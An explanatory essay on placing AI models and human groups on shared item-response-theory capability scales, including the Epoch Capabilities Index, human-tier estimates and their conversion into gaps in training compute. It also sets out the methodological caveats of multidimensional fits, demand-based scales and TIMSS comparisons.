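On a four-option question with c = 0.25 and a = 1, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 88%, and one unit less lowers it to 37%. If a is 0.5, the chances one unit above and below the difficulty are 78% and 47%, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of ability. The S-shaped scaling curve that runs from chance to 100% has the same form, with the logarithm of training compute in place of ability.

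Nobody observes θ, a or b directly, so a program searches for the values that best explain all the recorded answers at once. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. For example, adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula contains only the difference between them. Researchers who run school surveys often set the average to 500 and the standard deviation to 100.

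### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI adapted this approach to language models, first with Google DeepMind researchers in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and then in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results appear. Both use the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula describes scores on whole tests because answers to individual questions are often unavailable. It has no term for guessing.

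Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope with two tests of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the current index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points.

Models that have taken several tests let us put those tests on one scale. Suppose an old test has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Model A scores 27% on it, which puts its capability at −1, and model B scores 73%, which puts it at +1. B also takes a new test with slope 1 and scores 27%, so the new test's difficulty is one unit above B's capability, at +2. A third model has taken only the new test and scores 73%, so its capability is +3. It is four units above A, although the two never took the same test. In practice nobody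 knows the new test's slope in advance, so at least two models of different capability have to take both tests.

The 2025 version linked 38 tests using 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores from 179 models. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer tests, since those do little to connect the tests. They set the scale by assigning WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-5's score went from 2.65 to 150 only because the scale changed.

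One number per model predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on tests with more than 40 scores. Some of the remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on a coding test and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, while some Gemini models do the reverse.

### Human groups as test-takers

In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the 2025 scale by entering them into the table as if they were models. Each group's published scores determine its capability, just as a model's do. The dates in the table below come from a straight line fitted to the capabilities of the top three models over time.

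| Group | Capability | When the trend reaches it | Scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | December 2022 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH 40%, GSM8K 96.8%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | – | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
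| Top Performer | 4.53 | October 2027 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

ScienceQA consists of school science questions, and OSWorld tests the use of ordinary computer programs. On this scale, Skilled Generalists are just below Claude 3 Opus and Domain Experts are level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The forecast date for models to match Top Performers has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but that interval does not include the uncertainty in the Top Performer score.

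That uncertainty is considerable, because the whole tier depends on two scores, the Olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH and the best GeoBench player's 90%. Models had passed 90% on MATH by the end of 2024, almost three years before the trend reaches this tier in October 2027. Skill at locating photographs therefore probably determines most of the tier's height, and the 2027 date is a poor guide to when AI will match the best mathematicians or scientists. The committee tier has a similar weakness. Its 79.6% on PRBench Finance, a set of professional finance tasks, is the rate at which experts agreed with one another.

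The missing term for guessing distorts the lower tiers. Without it, the formula converts the generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond into an ordinary capability, although no level of ability produces a score below chance in the multiple-choice version of IRT. It also compresses MMLU. Solving the formula for the gap between capability and difficulty gives

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the score. The crowd workers' 34.5% and the estimated expert's 89.8% are then 2.8 / α apart. Correcting both for guessing first, to 12.7% and 86.4%, puts them 3.8 / α apart. With an unchanged slope, the correction would widen the gap between novice and expert on MMLU by a third.

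### Why average people outranked experts

The Policy Lab left eight of the 38 tests out of its main analysis: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. These are mostly tests of common sense or perception that are easy for people and were hard for models. With these tests included, Average Humans ranked above both Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts in capability.

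This happened because the scale measures a test's difficulty by how badly models do on it. In VPCT, test-takers predict what will happen in pictures of simple physical scenes. Three volunteers got everything right while models struggled, so the fit gave the test a high difficulty and the volunteers a capability well above it. Experts had little opportunity to get a similarly high capability estimate, since researchers had mostly given them hard science questions that even specialists often get wrong.

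The group then filled some of the gaps by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. This moved most expert tiers back above Average Humans, but Average Humans still came out higher than they should. The group suspects that missing data is the cause, because nobody had given average people the hard tests.

Dropping the eight tests restored the expected order but limited the scale to technical and scientific exams. It also removed WinoGrande, which had defined the original scale's zero, so the group anchored the new scale to ScienceQA instead. The new scale's units may therefore differ from the original's.

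### The gap in training compute

In the relation between capability and training compute from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, C = k × ln(F) + b, ten times the compute adds k × ln(10) units of capability. At the average k of 0.168 for Meta's Llama families, that is 0.39 units. Average Humans and Domain Experts are 2.54 − 0.55 = 1.99 units apart, so the compute width is

W = 1.99 / 0.39 = 5.1 OOMs

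This conversion combines one group's human tiers with a slope that another group estimated for a different purpose, and neither the Policy Lab nor Epoch AI published it. The result depends heavily on which models are used to estimate the slope.

| Models that set the slope | k | Units per OOM | Average Human to Domain Expert (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4.3 |
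| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 7.2 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.39 | 5.1 |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.51 | 3.9 |

Models in a single family share a recipe and differ mainly in size, so the widths from single-family fits measure effective compute. Fitting all models together gives a steeper slope, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Part of that slope comes from the better methods, so the resulting width of 3.9 is too low for effective compute.

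The width would also be smaller if the Policy Lab's units are smaller than the original scale's. The best models gain about 0.82 units a year on the Policy Lab's scale and 0.55 on the original. If that difference comes entirely from the units, the 1.99 units between the tiers equal only 1.33 on the original scale, and the width is 3.4 OOMs with the average slope and 2.9 to 4.8 across the three families. But models probably did improve somewhat faster on the Policy Lab's tests, because the group kept mainly technical ones, and reasoning models improved fastest on mathematics and science.

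The dates give a cruder check. The trend took 29 months to go from Average Human to Domain Expert, which is 2.9 OOMs at Redwood Research's rate of 1.2 effective OOMs a year.

The current index gives a third estimate. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Claude 3 Opus at 126.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6. These models are about level with Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts respectively, which are one unit apart, so a unit is worth roughly 18 points. If the two scales are proportional, Average Humans and Domain Experts are 36 points apart. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter model took ten times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter one, and it scored 15 points higher. At that rate, the 36-point gap equals 2.4 OOMs of compute. The Llama 3.1 models gained about 8 points per OOM from the smallest to the largest, which puts the gap at 4.6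 OOMs.

These slopes are uncertain too. The 90% interval for Llama 3.1 8B runs from 104 to 121, and moving its score across that range changes the family's slope from 14 points per OOM to about 4. The calculations put the width between 2 and 7 OOMs, with most between 3 and 5. An error of 0.3 units in either human tier would add or remove another 0.8 OOMs. An error that large is plausible for Average Humans, whose capability is based on two scores, one of them close to chance.

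### Four scales instead of one

In September 2026 the researchers who had added the human tiers published a version with four abilities per test-taker. Each test has four weights, a₁ to a₄, which determine how much each ability counts towards the score:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here d is the difficulty and g is the score from guessing, which the one-scale version lacked. The researchers named the abilities after the tests that depend on them most:

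- Fluid Intelligence, from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, from tests such as GPQA, WMDP and FrontierMath.
- Agentic Capabilities, from long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test.
- Legacy QA, from older question-answering tests.

The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did, and it could keep the tests that people find easy. But it has far more unknowns, and only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and test had a score. The average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities, and repeated runs of the fit gave different answers.

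They added two assumptions to make the runs agree. One mildly favours improvement from each model to its successor. The other strictly orders people, so that a Domain Expert is at least as good as a Skilled Generalist on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The ordering is sensible, but because it is assumed, the data no longer show whether experts come out above average people. In the March version, that result depended on removing tests.

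Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six. The difference was largest on Agentic Capabilities, where the tiers were 2.7 units lower on average. On Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, the two sets of placements were almost identical.

In the six majority runs, the best models are above every human tier on science, with probabilities of 0.85 to 0.95. On abstract puzzles, they have probably passed Average Humans but are below Domain Experts. The trend reaches the Domain Expert tier in spring 2027. The four minority runs still put the best models below Average Humans on puzzles. On Agentic Capabilities, the best models were reaching the Skilled Generalist tier around the time of publication. The human lead on Legacy QA means little because nobody has run those tests on recent models.

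These results make the width harder to define. On science, every model in the data since 2023 scores above all the human tiers, so these models don't show where the novice or the expert was passed. The researchers attribute this largely to breadth of recall, which the science tests reward and individual specialists lack. On puzzles, no model has passed the expert tier yet. A single width of about 5 OOMs therefore averages over some abilities on which models exceed experts and others on which they don't.

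### Scales defined by questions or by people

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines difficulty by what a question demands, whereas the Epoch index defines it by how models perform. The paper's collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions rated on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and volume, which is roughly how much work a question involves. A language model assigns the ratings using written rubrics that describe each level from 0 to 5 and above. A logic puzzle about how several overlapping groups relate might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds.

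A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale. Adding a new model changes the other scores on the Epoch index, but not here, because the levels come from the questions themselves.

ADeLe's levels do not by themselves show how a model compares with people, so Romero and colleagues tried to tie each level to the share of the world's population that could answer questions at that level. The original scales assumed that success becomes ten times rarer with each step up. To check this, the team took questions with known success rates from school surveys, cognitive tests and other sources. They described the people who had answered them to a language model and asked it to estimate the success rate for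 the whole world. They then calculated how much rarer success became with each level.

| Scale | How much rarer success becomes with each level |
|---|---|
| Volume | About 32 times |
| Attention | About 17 times |
| Knowledge | About 5 times |
| Comprehension | Hardly at all |

Going up four levels therefore makes success about 700 times rarer for Knowledge and about a million times rarer for Volume, so a one-level gap between a model and a person means something quite different on the two scales.

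Such a calibration could replace labels like "novice" and "expert" with shares of the population, such as one person in two and one in a thousand. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that each OOM improves a model's rank 20-fold. At that rate, going from one in two to one in a thousand would take about 2 OOMs.

The estimates for the whole world are the weak point because nobody can check them. Romero and colleagues tested the method where they could, by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asking them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. The method helped on ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, where its estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the subgroup's unadjusted success rate. On TIMSS, the international school survey, the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. The errors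 were 12 to 16 points, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true success rates, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates.

Nguyen and colleagues avoided extrapolating by using only people who had taken the test. For their TIMSS comparison, they used 88 published mathematics questions and the answers of about 4,000 eighth-grade pupils in each country or region, from random samples of schools. They estimated the difficulty and slope of every question from the pupils' answers, then placed two models that could read images, GPT-4 with Vision and Gemini-Pro-Vision, on the same scale.

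GPT-4 scored higher than the average pupil in every country. Its lead over second-placed South Korea was statistically significant by percentage of correct answers, but the two intervals overlapped on the IRT scale because IRT also counts the uncertainty that comes from the questions. Gemini-Pro-Vision ranked eighth by percentage of correct answers and seventh on the IRT scale.

This comparison is much better defined than one with crowd workers, but a test for 13- and 14-year-olds can't measure the gap between a pupil and a mathematician. Few other tests would work, because the method needs published questions and answers from representative samples of test takers. Nguyen and colleagues found that only TIMSS and the related reading survey, PIRLS, were readily usable.

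### What a shared scale assumes

Putting people and models on one scale assumes that a question measures the same thing in both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives an example from personality testing in which it does not. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to one item, but only about 6% of the variation in a language model's, so the item is a poor measure of the model's open-mindedness. Science questions should transfer better because they have correct answers, but we still need to check that they measure the same thing in people and models.

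Models and people often find the same questions hard, but the agreement varies widely between subjects and tests, according to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026). Ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil. Where models and people rank the difficulty of questions differently, a human group's place on the scale depends on which tests it took, as it did with the eight common-sense tests.

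Item response theory (IRT) also needs suitable data. Schools typically give a few dozen questions to thousands of pupils, while AI researchers give thousands of questions to a few dozen models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions with four common estimation tools in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* The older tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and the faster ones gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Human tiers are an extreme case of sparse data, with a handful of groups and two to four scores for most of them.

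Plain averages are a risky alternative. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in simulations that they can fail badly when many scores are missing and the tests differ in difficulty, and it recommends reporting IRT rankings alongside them. The human data have both problems. A plain average would count the crowd workers' 88.4% on ScienceQA as a better result than either specialist score on GPQA Diamond, although the ScienceQA questions were much easier.

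A more basic objection is that the distances on the scale depend on which curve the researchers chose. With a slope of 1, the formula counts the steps from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% as one unit each. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve. Another curve would leave the models in much the same order but stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others.

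New tests can distort the distances too, because designers aim them just beyond what current models can do. If designers started writing tests that cover a narrower range of ability, scores would rise faster on each test even if models were improving at the same rate. The fit can distinguish narrower tests from faster improvement only if the curve has the same shape on every test.

Dividing a capability gap by a single slope assumes that each point takes the same proportional increase in compute everywhere on the scale. This appears not to hold for the Llama 3.1 models, which gained about 11 points per OOM of compute on the current index from the smallest model to the middle one and 4.5 from the middle one to the largest.

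If models with known compute score on both sides of a human tier, their order is enough to find the crossing point. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 126.2 on the Epoch AI index, about level with Skilled Generalists. Domain Experts, at 144.6, fall between Claude Opus 4 (143.0) and Grok 4 (146.9), which took an estimated 0.9 and 1.4 OOMs more raw compute than GPT-4. The slope method gives 2.6 OOMs of effective compute for the same gap, and better methods between 2023 and 2025 could account for the difference. The lower end of the scale is harder to check this way because the Policy Lab names no model that is level with Average Humans.
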